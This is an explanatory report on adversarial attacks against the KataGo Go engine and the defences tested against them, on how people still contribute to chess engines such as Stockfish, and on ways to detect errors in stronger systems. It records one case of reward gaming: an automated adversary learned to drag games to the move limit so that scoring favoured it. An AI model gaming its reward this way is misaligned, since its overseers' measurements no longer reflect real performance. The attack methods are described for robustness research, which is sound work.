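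A failed attack is poor evidence that a defence is sound. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the KataGo versions they were trained to beat, so those versions looked robust until the ninth adversary beat them all, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining a mediocre plan. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a plan that worked against high amounts of search, so nobody could tell from a flat training curve whether to stop training.

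### Expert positions and automated attackers compared

Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that networks learn more per game from hand-picked positions than from whole games against an adversary. A rough calculation from their figures supports this. If the original adversary's win rate fell after, say, 300 million training steps with 0.08% of games starting from Wu's positions, about 240,000 of those steps used relevant material. The first automated defence stopped improving after about 16 million steps, of which about 10%, or 1.6 million, came from games against the adversary. By this count the expert's positions were several times more efficient, although the two defences used different networks and the researchers didn't measure them at the same level of search.

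The difference is unsurprising, because most of a game against the adversary has little to do with its trick. In the game that Pelrine analysed, more than 100 moves separated the start of the encirclement from the decisive mistake. An expert can make a training position that begins just before the mistake, then make a second version with one more liberty.

The low share of special games also protected KataGo's ordinary play. The version from the ninth round was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, though it was still clearly superhuman. The team had chosen to accept some loss of strength.

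Automation scales better than manual work because it needs little knowledge of Go and can run unattended, whereas Wu had to spend hours on positions and rely on other people to find new ones. But finding attacks took far more compute than defending against them. Over nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 it took to train KataGo to resist them. In the fourth round, KataGo trained for eight GPU-days, and training the attack that followed took 1,195.

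Automated attackers still needed human supervision. While training the gift adversary, the team noticed that it had learned to prolong games with endless ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, which could favour a player who would have lost if the game had continued. At one stage 59% of games ended this way. The team began counting these games as losses, but that only reduced the share to 22%. They then made the penalty heavier than for an ordinary loss, and the behaviour disappeared.

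Evidence about which defence generalised better is limited. The ninth-round adversary, which had never trained against the December 2023 network, won 36% of its games against it at 4,096 visits. The narrow cyclic adversary, which was trained to beat that network, won only 5% of its games against the final KataGo of the automated process. This may mean that nine rounds of varied attacks gave broader protection than Wu's positions did. But the ninth-round adversary had received much more training than the narrow cyclic one, so it may just have been a better attacker.

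The two methods weren't really independent, either. Wu took his first positions from an adversary that took 2,223 GPU-days to train, and in 2024 he used positions from two more adversaries. He was efficient because he knew how to use an attack once a machine had found it.

### A different kind of network

If the layout of KataGo's network caused the fault, a different layout might remove it without training on special positions. Tseng and colleagues tested this with the vision transformer engine described earlier, starting with 4 layers and increasing to 8 and then 16. They estimated that the engine matched the strongest human players at 32,768 visits and was superhuman at 65,536.

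Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this engine at 512 visits. The adversary loses to amateurs, so a top-level engine shouldn't lose to it at all. A version of the adversary retrained against the engine won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at that setting, and found this the easiest of the human attacks on the defended engines. As the engine grew stronger during training, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary.

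The weakness may persist because 16 layers are too few to follow a large loop across the board. To test this, the team built a loop on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are shorter. Black was winning, but over ten trials at 512 visits the engine gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the team swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits the engine evaluated the original position correctly. The error on the smaller board makes lack of depth a less likely explanation, though a much deeper transformer could still behave differently.

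A mixture of the two designs has shown some promise. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. They took 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo and had the adversary continue each one 30 times from a position with a loop. It succeeded in 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 23.9% against the mixed one. But the researchers didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's own repair had looked even better until someone trained a new adversary against it.

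Their experiment also suggests that self-play alone may not explain the weakness. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, yet the convolutional one still often mistook a doomed loop for a safe one. Tseng and colleagues had suggested self-play as the most likely remaining cause after ruling out convolution, but the scarcity of loops in the training games fits both sets of results better. These networks were fairly small, however, so they may have lost some of the positions simply because they were weak.

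### Why people need fewer examples

Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if a person could not improve its results by taking over a few decisions. In their test, an imagined all-knowing observer chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over. The system fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the system.

None of the defended engines passed. A person could counter the main cyclic attacks by capturing the adversary's stones inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop. Those stones have few liberties and no good way to escape, so an amateur would make the right decision almost every time.

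On the All Things Go podcast, published in edited form by Go Magic, Wu attributed KataGo's remaining mistakes to a combinatorial explosion of cases. The result of a capturing race depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, the size of any eyes, any kos, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. As an invented example, a fight around a loop might involve ten possible liberty counts for the loop, ten for the group surrounding it, five for the stones inside, nine areas of the board, three kinds of eye, and a ko or no ko, which makes 27,000 combinations. Training can correct KataGo's play in most of these cases and still leave a few that an adversary will find.

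A person who understands that the stones form one connected group, and that each liberty counts once, can apply this to all 27,000. Training only adjusts the network until its answers on the examples improve, and many adjustments would do that without teaching it the general rule. The network may learn an exception for a loop of a certain size in a certain place while keeping its faulty method for the rest. The history of the attacks fits this account, because the adversaries kept succeeding by changing the loop's position, size or the stones inside it.

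In the automated rounds, each version of KataGo could still beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data continued to include games from every previous round. But what it had learned didn't generalize to the next variation. This was better than a commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted in 2023, which was that KataGo might learn to defend against loops in one corner, lose that ability when the adversary moved to another corner, and keep repeating the cycle.

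### How much safer did KataGo become?

One way to measure the progress is by the cost of a successful attack. Write $C(\sigma)$ for the computing needed to train an adversary $\sigma$. Tseng and colleagues define the training-compute robustness of an engine $\pi$, at level $p$, as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\sigma}\,\{\,C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

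where the adversary may use no more computing per move than the engine. With $p$ at 50%, this can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because a copy of the engine would win half its games. An attack is therefore cheap if it wins at least half its games at a small fraction of that cost. As with exploitability, any particular attack gives only a bound, and a cheaper one may exist.

| Defended engine | Adversary | Win rate at lower search | Win rate at higher search | Adversary's training cost as a share of the engine's |
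|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained original | 47% (4,096 visits) | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | Falls sharply above 1,024 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow cyclic | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger loop | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
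| KataGo after nine rounds | New, with bamboo joints | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original | 2.5% before retraining (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the team started from. This makes the last figure especially large, because the transformer engine had trained for only 563 GPU-days, a quarter of what the original adversary took to train. That row shows that transformers can have the fault, but not that exploiting it takes little compute.

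The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits. The best adversary against the May 2024 network needed about 65% more computing in total and won less often at 65,536 visits. Completely new attacks tended to fail once KataGo searched deeply. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, concluded that attacks on the December 2023 network were harder to execute but that its defences were still incomplete.

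However, every engine in the table often lost to at least one adversary trained after its defence was in place. The May 2024 network had trained on loop positions for 17 months, yet an attacker trained with 9% as much compute as the network could win more than half their games. Someone who needs an engine to be right in every position, or who expects a determined opponent, can't rely on this kind of repair. The repair was probably a success for players reviewing ordinary games, because the loops that KataGo still misjudges hardly ever arise unless someone tries to produce them.

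Wu said on the podcast that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of loop positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network truly reliable in such positions. The work also needs continual upkeep. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes an unofficial network, released in April 2025, that was about as strong as the official ones in normal games or slightly stronger. According to the page, it might fall behind on repairs to blind spots because training on those continued through 2025.

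KataGo's official networks changed more fundamentally in summer 2026, when it introduced transformer networks. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, promised users significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it gave no results for loops. The vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness, but that engine had trained without any of Wu's positions. Nobody seems to have published an attack on a transformer trained on them, so it isn't known whether combining the new design with Wu's positions works better than either did alone.

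## What do people still contribute to chess engines?

Chess engines overtook the best human players about twenty years before Go engines did, so they give a longer record of how the expert's job changes afterwards. Grandmasters once helped decide how an engine should evaluate a position. Now a trained network evaluates positions, and people mostly propose changes to the program, choose openings for its test games and report positions it still gets wrong.

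### From handwritten knowledge to a network

Early chess engines judged positions with a formula that people wrote by hand. In simplified form it was a weighted sum:

$$V(x) = \sum_j w_j\, f_j(x)$$

Each $f_j(x)$ measures one feature of the position $x$, such as how many extra pawns White has or how exposed a king is. The weight $w_j$ is the value of that feature, in pawns. Chess experts could suggest new features and correct the weights.

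Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, advised the IBM team that built Deep Blue. He played training games against the machine, pointed out what it misjudged and worked on its openings. Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. It wasn't yet clearly stronger than the best people, so the engineers had good reason to trust a grandmaster who disagreed with it.

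Larry Kaufman did similar work once engines were clearly ahead of human players. He helped design the evaluation of Rybka 3, released in 2008 when Rybka was the leading engine, and later that of Komodo. In 1999 he had estimated, from games between strong players, that having both bishops is worth about an extra half pawn. An expert can supply such an estimate without being able to beat the engine, because programmers can test whether it helps by playing the new version against the old one. But programmers were also improving the engines' search at the same time, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many Elo points Benjamin or Kaufman added.

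Stockfish, the open-source engine that came to dominate computer chess, also began with a handwritten evaluation. It added a neural network on 6 August 2020, according to its blog. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* credits shogi programmers with the method, called NNUE. A move changes only a few pieces, so the engine can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

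The network still roughly halved the speed of the search. Even so, the new version scored at least 80 Elo points above the old one in tests that August, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page. Stockfish 12, released on 2 September 2020, used the network by default. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that it was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, though that figure also includes other improvements.

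The developers kept the handwritten evaluation for almost three more years without changing it. They hoped to get further inputs for the network or ideas for the search from it, but this "did not materialize", according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. By the time they removed it, Stockfish used it only in positions where a large difference in material had nearly decided the game.

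On 11 July 2023, Stockfish's developers deleted its handwritten evaluation function, about a quarter of the engine's code, though they still thought it was probably the best of its kind. A blog post, *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), reports a loss of 2.35 Elo points, but it's unclear where that figure comes from.

| Release | Evaluation | Reported gain in Elo |
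|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | Network by default, with the handwritten code still available | About 130 over Stockfish 11 |
| Stockfish 16.1 (2024) | Handwritten code gone, small second network added | Up to 27 over its predecessor |
| Stockfish 17 (2024) | Networks only | Up to 46 over Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | New inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 over Stockfish 17 |
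| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | New inputs for pairs of pawns, second network gone | Up to 44 over Stockfish 18 |

Stockfish kept improving without the handwritten code, but each release contained many other changes, so the gains don't show that deleting the code helped. The small network in Stockfish 16.1 took over the code's last job, judging nearly decided positions quickly. The developers removed that network too in Stockfish 19, because it did badly in some positions.

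People still put some chess knowledge into the network's inputs. Contributors to Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, much as David Wu gave KataGo inputs for ladders. People choose which relationships to encode directly, and training determines how much each one matters. The training data comes from machines. Stockfish 18's developers used more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that follows AlphaZero's approach.

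### How Fishtest tests a change

Stockfish's contributors can rarely tell by looking at a change whether it will make the engine stronger. They submit it to Fishtest, a system that runs test games on volunteers' computers:

1. Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one. Each opening appears in a pair of games, so that both versions play both sides.
2. The first games are short, with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move.
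3. If the change passes, it usually goes through a second test at six times that speed limit.
4. The maintainers review changes that pass and decide whether to add them.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two hypotheses, that the change is worth $e_0$ Elo points and that it is worth a larger amount, $e_1$. As results arrive, Fishtest calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

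$$\text{LLR} = \log \frac{P(\text{results} \mid e_1)}{P(\text{results} \mid e_0)}$$

The ratio rises when the results fit $e_1$ better and falls when they fit $e_0$ better. The change passes if the ratio reaches the upper bound and fails if it reaches the lower one. *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, includes code with the standard bounds:

$$\text{upper} = \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

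Here $\alpha$ is the chance of passing a change that is worth only $e_0$, and $\beta$ is the chance of failing one that is worth $e_1$. With both at 5%, the bounds are $\pm\log 19$, or about ±2.94.

The two hypotheses don't specify how often each result should occur. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest fills in the missing probabilities with the values that best fit the data under each hypothesis. It counts the results of pairs, which have five possible scores from 0 to 2 points. For small differences in strength, the log-likelihood ratio is close to

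$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{N}{2}\,(t_1 - t_0)\,(2t - t_0 - t_1)$$

where $N$ is the number of games and $t$ is the average score above 50%, divided by the standard deviation per game. The values $t_0$ and $t_1$ are what the two hypotheses predict for $t$. Fishtest states its hypotheses in "normalised Elo", which is about $347t$.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a test of a change to null-move pruning, a shortcut that lets the search abandon a line early if a player would be doing well even after skipping a turn. In the short test, the changed version won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286, a score of 50.22%. The results of the pairs give a standard deviation of about 0.2575 per game, so $t$ is about 0.00859. The hypotheses were 0 and 2 points of normalised Elo, which makes $t_0$ zero and $t_1$ about 0.005756. The formula then gives

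$$\text{LLR} \approx 44{,}736 \times 0.005756 \times (0.01719 - 0.00576) \approx 2.94$$

which matches the value that Fishtest recorded. The change also passed the long test, after 95,880 games. In ordinary Elo it gained about 1.5 points.

Gains this small are typical. Pollock's *Ptnml(0-2)* cites a change that passed a long test with an estimated gain of 1.11 Elo after 184,664 games. An engine with that advantage scores about one extra point every 630 games, so no grandmaster could detect the difference by playing against both versions. Experts can still propose ideas, but their opinion of an idea matters little once they have submitted it.

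Most ideas for improving Stockfish fail. For version 15, its developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Contributors' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. If all 13,000 changes had been worthless, a single test with a 5% error rate would have let about 650 through by luck. A second independent test with the same error rate would reduce that to about 33. Many of the failed ideas probably weakened the engine and so were less likely to pass, which suggests that most of the 200 were real improvements.

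### Why the test games start from unbalanced openings

From the normal starting position, strong engines now draw almost every game against each other, according to Stockfish's FAQ. If 98% of games are draws, at most about 4% of pairs of games can show any difference between two versions. Fishtest therefore starts its games from positions in which one side already has an advantage.

One of its books of openings, named in *Useful data*, covers advantages from +0.90 to +1.19. On Stockfish's current scale, +1.00 means that the favoured side has a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. If the book's scale is similar, each game is about equally likely to end in a win for the favoured side or a draw. A slightly better engine will win a few more of these games when it has the favoured side and draw a few more when it has the other.

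The February 2026 test shows the benefit. In the short test, 48% of games were draws, and 49% of pairs had a winner. One version won both games in 1.4% of pairs, so nearly all the pairs with a winner were decided by a small difference, such as a win with the good side and a draw with the bad one.

Playing each opening twice also cancels out much of the luck. When both versions win with the side the opening favors, the pair is tied and gives little evidence of which version is stronger. If Fishtest treated the two games in a pair as independent, it would estimate nearly twice the variance and need nearly twice as many games for the same certainty.

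The advantage mustn't be too large, because if the favoured side always won, every pair would be tied and the test would again show no difference between the engines. People therefore have to decide how unbalanced the openings should be and where to find them. For Stockfish 16.1, the developers introduced a book ten times larger than the last one, with positions that human players had supplied by playing, all taken from the database of the website Lichess.

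The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also uses selected openings in its final match, the Superfinal, and each engine plays both sides. Chessdom's *stockfish claims its 19th tcec title defeating reckless in the superfinal* lists the scores. In the match before Season 22, Stockfish had 19 wins, 7 losses and 74 draws against Leela. In Season 29, in early 2026, it had 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws against Reckless. The change of opponent may explain some of the fall in draws.

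More decisive games don't automatically make the result clearer. If every game is treated as independent, Stockfish's 41–23 lead is about as convincing as its earlier 19–7 lead. Getting more information from unbalanced openings requires comparing the two games in each pair, because a loss with the worse side means little if Stockfish then wins with the better one.

Grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose the openings for an experiment in *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind study of AlphaZero. He picked 74 positions that strongly favoured one side, to avoid too many draws. Only about 3% of the games between the study's main new player and ordinary AlphaZero were draws, but the researchers still averaged the results over 500 repetitions.

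Choosing good openings from a few hundred games each would be hard. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) simulated a comparison of ten openings with 290 games each, assuming that their true win rates typically differed by a few percentage points. The opening with the best results had the highest true win rate only about 44% of the time.

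### Programming skill and chess knowledge

Some contributions to engines need no chess knowledge. In November 2025, a contributor sped up the code that handles threats, making the whole engine about 5% faster without changing how it evaluated or searched. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251113-2113* (2025) records that the change passed the short test after only 23,168 games. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), even a 1% speed-up had nearly an 85% chance of passing the long test.

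Machine-learning skill can bring larger gains. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced a new network design that made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than an older network of about the same size. Stockfish's developers, by comparison, took 14 months to gain about 46 points between versions 16 and 17. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC's Cup 11 using the new design.

Chess knowledge matters more when someone notices a fault that hardly affects the average result. Repairing such a fault might never show a gain on Fishtest, so the developers can test whether the repair does any harm. In November 2025 they fixed a problem that sometimes left Stockfish stuck during a search. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) lists two tests of the fix, each comparing the hypothesis of a 1.75-point loss with that of a 0.25-point gain. The fix passed both, after about 126,000 and 115,000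 games, even though the estimated gain was close to zero.

Collections of positions can reveal improvements that test games miss. After a change that helped Stockfish remember forced checkmates, the engine found 3,437 of them in a set of 6,554 positions, up from 3,337. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records that the change passed the short test but failed a long one. The maintainers still added it to the development version, so they don't rely on a single test for every decision.

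Language models can now do some of the work of writing down chess concepts. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had eight models propose features as short programs and kept the ones that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones. One of GPT-5.5's features gave a side with two bishops a bonus of 0.4 pawns, close to Kaufman's estimate.

The purpose was to explain Stockfish's moves to people, not to improve its play. Fifteen titled players preferred these explanations to the models' ordinary ones in about 60% of comparisons, though the margin of error included an even split. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time, so their judgments were not a very precise test.

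### Fortresses and Penrose's position

People can still recognise some positions that engines misjudge. The best-known examples are fortresses, in which the weaker side has a defence that the opponent can't break, even with extra pieces. A person can see that all the ways through are blocked. An engine usually gives the extra pieces a high value, and its search keeps finding harmless moves without reaching the end of the game. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but that is often too far ahead for the search to reach.

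In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, publicised a position designed to confuse engines. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and so is ahead by 29 points on the usual scale, where a pawn is worth one. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reported that an average player should be able to see that White can draw.

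White's pawns lock in Black's king, queen and rooks, so Black can move only its bishops. All three bishops are on dark squares, so they can never attack a king on a light square. White can therefore move the king between light squares for the rest of the game. The main danger is that White will take a rook, because that would free the trapped pieces.

This misjudgement doesn't necessarily make an engine lose. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, wrote that an engine playing White would find the right moves while still estimating that it was losing. Dann Corbit made the same point in *Penrose Puzzle*, a forum thread. But the error could matter earlier in the game, when an engine with the extra pieces may enter a fortress that it evaluates as winning, or one with fewer pieces may avoid a fortress that would secure a draw. A person who uses the engine for analysis will also get the wrong evaluation.

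Strong players have used the first of these errors to win. Zahavy and colleagues recount that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka in 2008 by closing the position and giving up material. Rybka overestimated its chances, pressed too hard for a win and lost.

Zahavy's team built a set of 53 positions from Penrose's puzzle, a second puzzle like it and other fortresses, adding or removing pieces to make variations. A web version of Stockfish, weaker than the full engine, gave inconsistent answers. It correctly judged one variation to be a draw, but misjudged it when the researchers added a single black pawn that didn't affect the blockade. It also judged one winning position to be a draw, so overvaluing extra pieces wasn't its only fault.

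### Training AlphaZero on the puzzles

The researchers tested whether AlphaZero could learn these positions without seeing the answers. A small version correctly evaluated 3.64% of the set after a search of a million simulations. They then trained another small version that began half of its self-play games from the normal start and half from puzzle positions, and it evaluated 96.23% correctly.

This is the same method as KataGo's seeded positions. The researchers also started some games with the 50-move count partly used up, so that the draw was closer. That raised the score to 100%.

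They ran two further tests to see how far this knowledge would transfer:

- When they trained AlphaZero on 36 positions chosen at random, it correctly evaluated 88.24% of the other 17, which included variations of positions it had trained on.
- When they left out Penrose's main position and all its variations, it correctly evaluated only 11.76% of those.

AlphaZero had learned about particular blockades but not the general idea of a fortress. KataGo had a similar problem with loops of stones.

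The team's main experiment tried to improve AlphaZero without training it on any puzzles. They trained ten players that shared one network, with an extra input to identify each player. Player 0 tried only to win. For the other nine, the reward also depended on playing differently:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{result}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{difference}}$$

The second term rewarded a player for putting its pieces on different squares from its most similar teammate. The reward fell to zero once the two were different enough, so that players wouldn't play worse just to be different. On each puzzle, all ten players searched the position, and a rule based on their estimates chose which answer to use.

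The table gives the share of puzzles solved with long searches in the full-size experiment. The second set contains 200 positions that computer chess hobbyists had collected because the positions were hard for engines.

| Player | Penrose set | Hobbyists' set |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.2% | 73.9% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% | 66.0% |
| Player 0 of the diverse team | 50.3% | 68.4% |
| Diverse team, answer chosen by the rule | 49.7% | 77.6% |
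| Diverse team, if it always chose the best player | 54.7% | 84.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% | 87.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58.5% | 87.6% |

Diversity helped much more on the hobbyists' puzzles than on Penrose's. Even choosing the best of the ten players for each puzzle would have left nearly half the Penrose set unsolved. The rule for choosing among them also often failed to pick the player with the right answer. The researchers trained each full-size system only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

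Full-size engines were better than the small AlphaZero's 3.64% suggests. The full-size AlphaZero got about 41% of the Penrose set right with the same million simulations and no special training. But training the small version on the relevant positions had a far larger effect than making the system bigger or more diverse.

### How do 2026 engines handle fortresses?

Crystal, a version of Stockfish by Joseph Ellis, includes code written to detect fortresses. With two minutes per position, it solved 54.5% of the 53 Penrose positions, compared with 42.3% for Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes, it solved only about one more position than Stockfish. Handwritten knowledge can therefore still save an engine a lot of search, at least on the kind of position it was written for. Stockfish's developers have less reason to add such code, because fortresses are rare in test games and the extra checks take time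 in every other position.

Stockfish's developers reported in January 2026 that Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but they gave no figures. They attributed the improvement partly to a method that adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search. Nobody seems to have published results for the newest engines on the Penrose set, so the other evidence comes mostly from individual positions.

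In January 2026, the forum user gflohr (2026) posted a simple drawn endgame in which Black has an extra bishop that can't help its pawn promote. Stockfish 17.1 gave Black only a small advantage, a minor error compared with the huge scores that engines used to give Penrose's position. Endgame tables contain the exact result for every position with up to seven pieces, and gflohr's position has only five, so an engine with access to them would not make the error.

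A harder test came in March 2026, from a puzzle that a chess composer had entered in a 2025 competition. In the thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (Corbit, 2026), a user named Peter Martan reported that Stockfish and Leela both ranked the correct first move highest. But Stockfish didn't evaluate the position as a draw until he had played the solution as far as White's eighth move, and Leela didn't until the tenth. Crystal 9 first evaluated the position as level, then as winning for Black, and in one run its evaluation had returned to a draw by 45 seconds, after it had examined nearly two billion positions.

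Corbit was trying his own remedy in the same thread. His code looks back along the line the engine is searching and counts how many moves have passed without either side's evaluation improving. If the count is high, the engine relies less on the null-move shortcut, so it searches the apparently stuck position more carefully. The idea comes from how people recognise a fortress. Corbit hadn't posted any results showing whether it helped.

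## How can an expert tell that a stronger system is wrong?

When an expert disagrees with a much stronger system, the expert is usually wrong. Suppose that in every 1,000 positions, an engine misjudges 5 and a good player misjudges 200. If the player spots two of the engine's errors, the player and the engine will disagree about roughly 202 positions, and the player will be right about two of them, or about 1%.

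A check that doesn't depend on the player's authority can improve these odds, but it has to be very accurate. Suppose it confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 1% of false ones. In the 202 disputes, it will confirm about 1.8 real faults and 2 false ones, so a confirmed fault is still slightly more likely to be false than real. If a second check with the same accuracy is added, about 99% of the faults confirmed by both will be real, but only if the two checks don't tend to make the same mistakes.

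### Exact solvers and endgame tables

An exact solver calculates the right answer, so it can settle a dispute. Nobody can solve a whole game of Go, but some late endgames are simple enough. The solver first finds the stones and territory that are already safe, which leaves several small areas that can't affect one another. It then calculates how much each move gains in its area. If one move's gain is at least as good as every other move's, whatever happens elsewhere, that move is optimal. Otherwise the solver searches the remaining candidates.

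In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As the researchers doubled the visits ten times, to 102,400, the success rate rose at first but later fell.

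KataGo did much better on easier positions, many of which had between four and ten winning moves. With 100 visits, it chose a winning move in 98% of 126 positions taken from perfect play of the problems. But winning a game requires many correct moves in a row, and when KataGo played against the solver from these positions with 500 visits a move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

An expert who says that KataGo missed a bigger move can also be right without having found a fault, because KataGo's move may still win. In 125 of the positions, one gain was better than all the others. KataGo with 100 visits chose a winning move in 97.6% of them but a move with the largest gain in only 85%.

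Chess has endgame tables, which programs build backwards from checkmate. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to check Leela's moves in about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. Without search, Leela's strong network threw away a win or a draw in 47,586 positions. With 400 simulations, it did so in 714, or about one in 29,000. In one example, two king moves won, but Leela chose a third that only drew. It needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

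The tables can also reveal a pattern in an engine's mistakes that a person would notice. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested both engines without search in endgames where Black had only a king and a pawn. When White had a queen and a rook, Stockfish missed just 0.26% of the wins, but in 87% of those mistakes White could have captured the pawn, which human players rarely miss. People normally use Stockfish with search, and a search of only 400 positions removed most of the errors in four other endgames the researchers retested.

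Lichess' *Op1* describes a recent extension of the tables to eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in practice. One such position comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match. Analysts took about thirty years to conclude convincingly that a single bishop move would have saved Black, and the new table confirms it.

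Complete eight-piece tables are not expected soon, so most disputes about chess still can't be settled this way. The new tables count moves to checkmate, a capture or a promotion, so they don't always show whether a position can be won under the 50-move rule. An expert may therefore be correct that a position is drawn under that rule, even if a table correctly lists it as a win without the rule.

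### Playing on and searching longer

Without a solver, an expert can play the position out. A player who believes an engine's group is in danger can attack it and let the engine defend with no limit on its search. Capturing the group doesn't prove that the engine misjudged the original position, because the engine may have made its mistake later. The player has to go back and try other defences. A failed attack is even weaker evidence about the original position, since a better player might have succeeded.

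Searching longer is easier and removes many false alarms. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined a form of chess that shuffles the pieces at the start. With a search ten half-moves deep, Stockfish gave White a large advantage in some starting positions. At depth 40, the highest evaluations were all close to +0.79, and none of the top three positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. If someone had reported the early evaluations as faults, the cause would mostly have been too short a search.

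*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) used a stricter procedure to find truly level positions. Stockfish 18 searched each one to depths of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 28. The researchers accepted a position only if the last three evaluations agreed to within half a pawn and the final one was within a tenth of a pawn of zero. Of 7,465 positions that had looked roughly equal at depth 12, only 1,661 passed. Leela then evaluated those too.

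A second engine is useful because the first can repeat its mistake even when it searches longer. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a puzzle in which the engine Leela missed a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a capture and only 7.4% followed the check that starts the mate. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes another case, in which Leela missed a mate in five moves that an engine with a conventional search would typically find almost instantly. Once an engine finds such a mate, a person can check the moves without trusting either program.

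KataGo can even abandon a correct answer as it searches. In one of Husna and Müller's problems, it began to choose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one. Throughout the search, it gave many of the losing moves high chances of winning. A switch therefore shows that the evaluation is unstable, but the later move isn't necessarily better.

### Answers that cannot all be right

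A consistency test can show that a system is wrong without anyone knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, express the idea as a rule:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $P$ is a relation between the inputs, and $Q$ is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. For example, if one chess position is the same as another with the colours swapped, the player to move must have the same chances in both. If the system gives different answers for the two positions, at least one is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

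The researchers applied four such tests to Leela, with 400 search nodes per position. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
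| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

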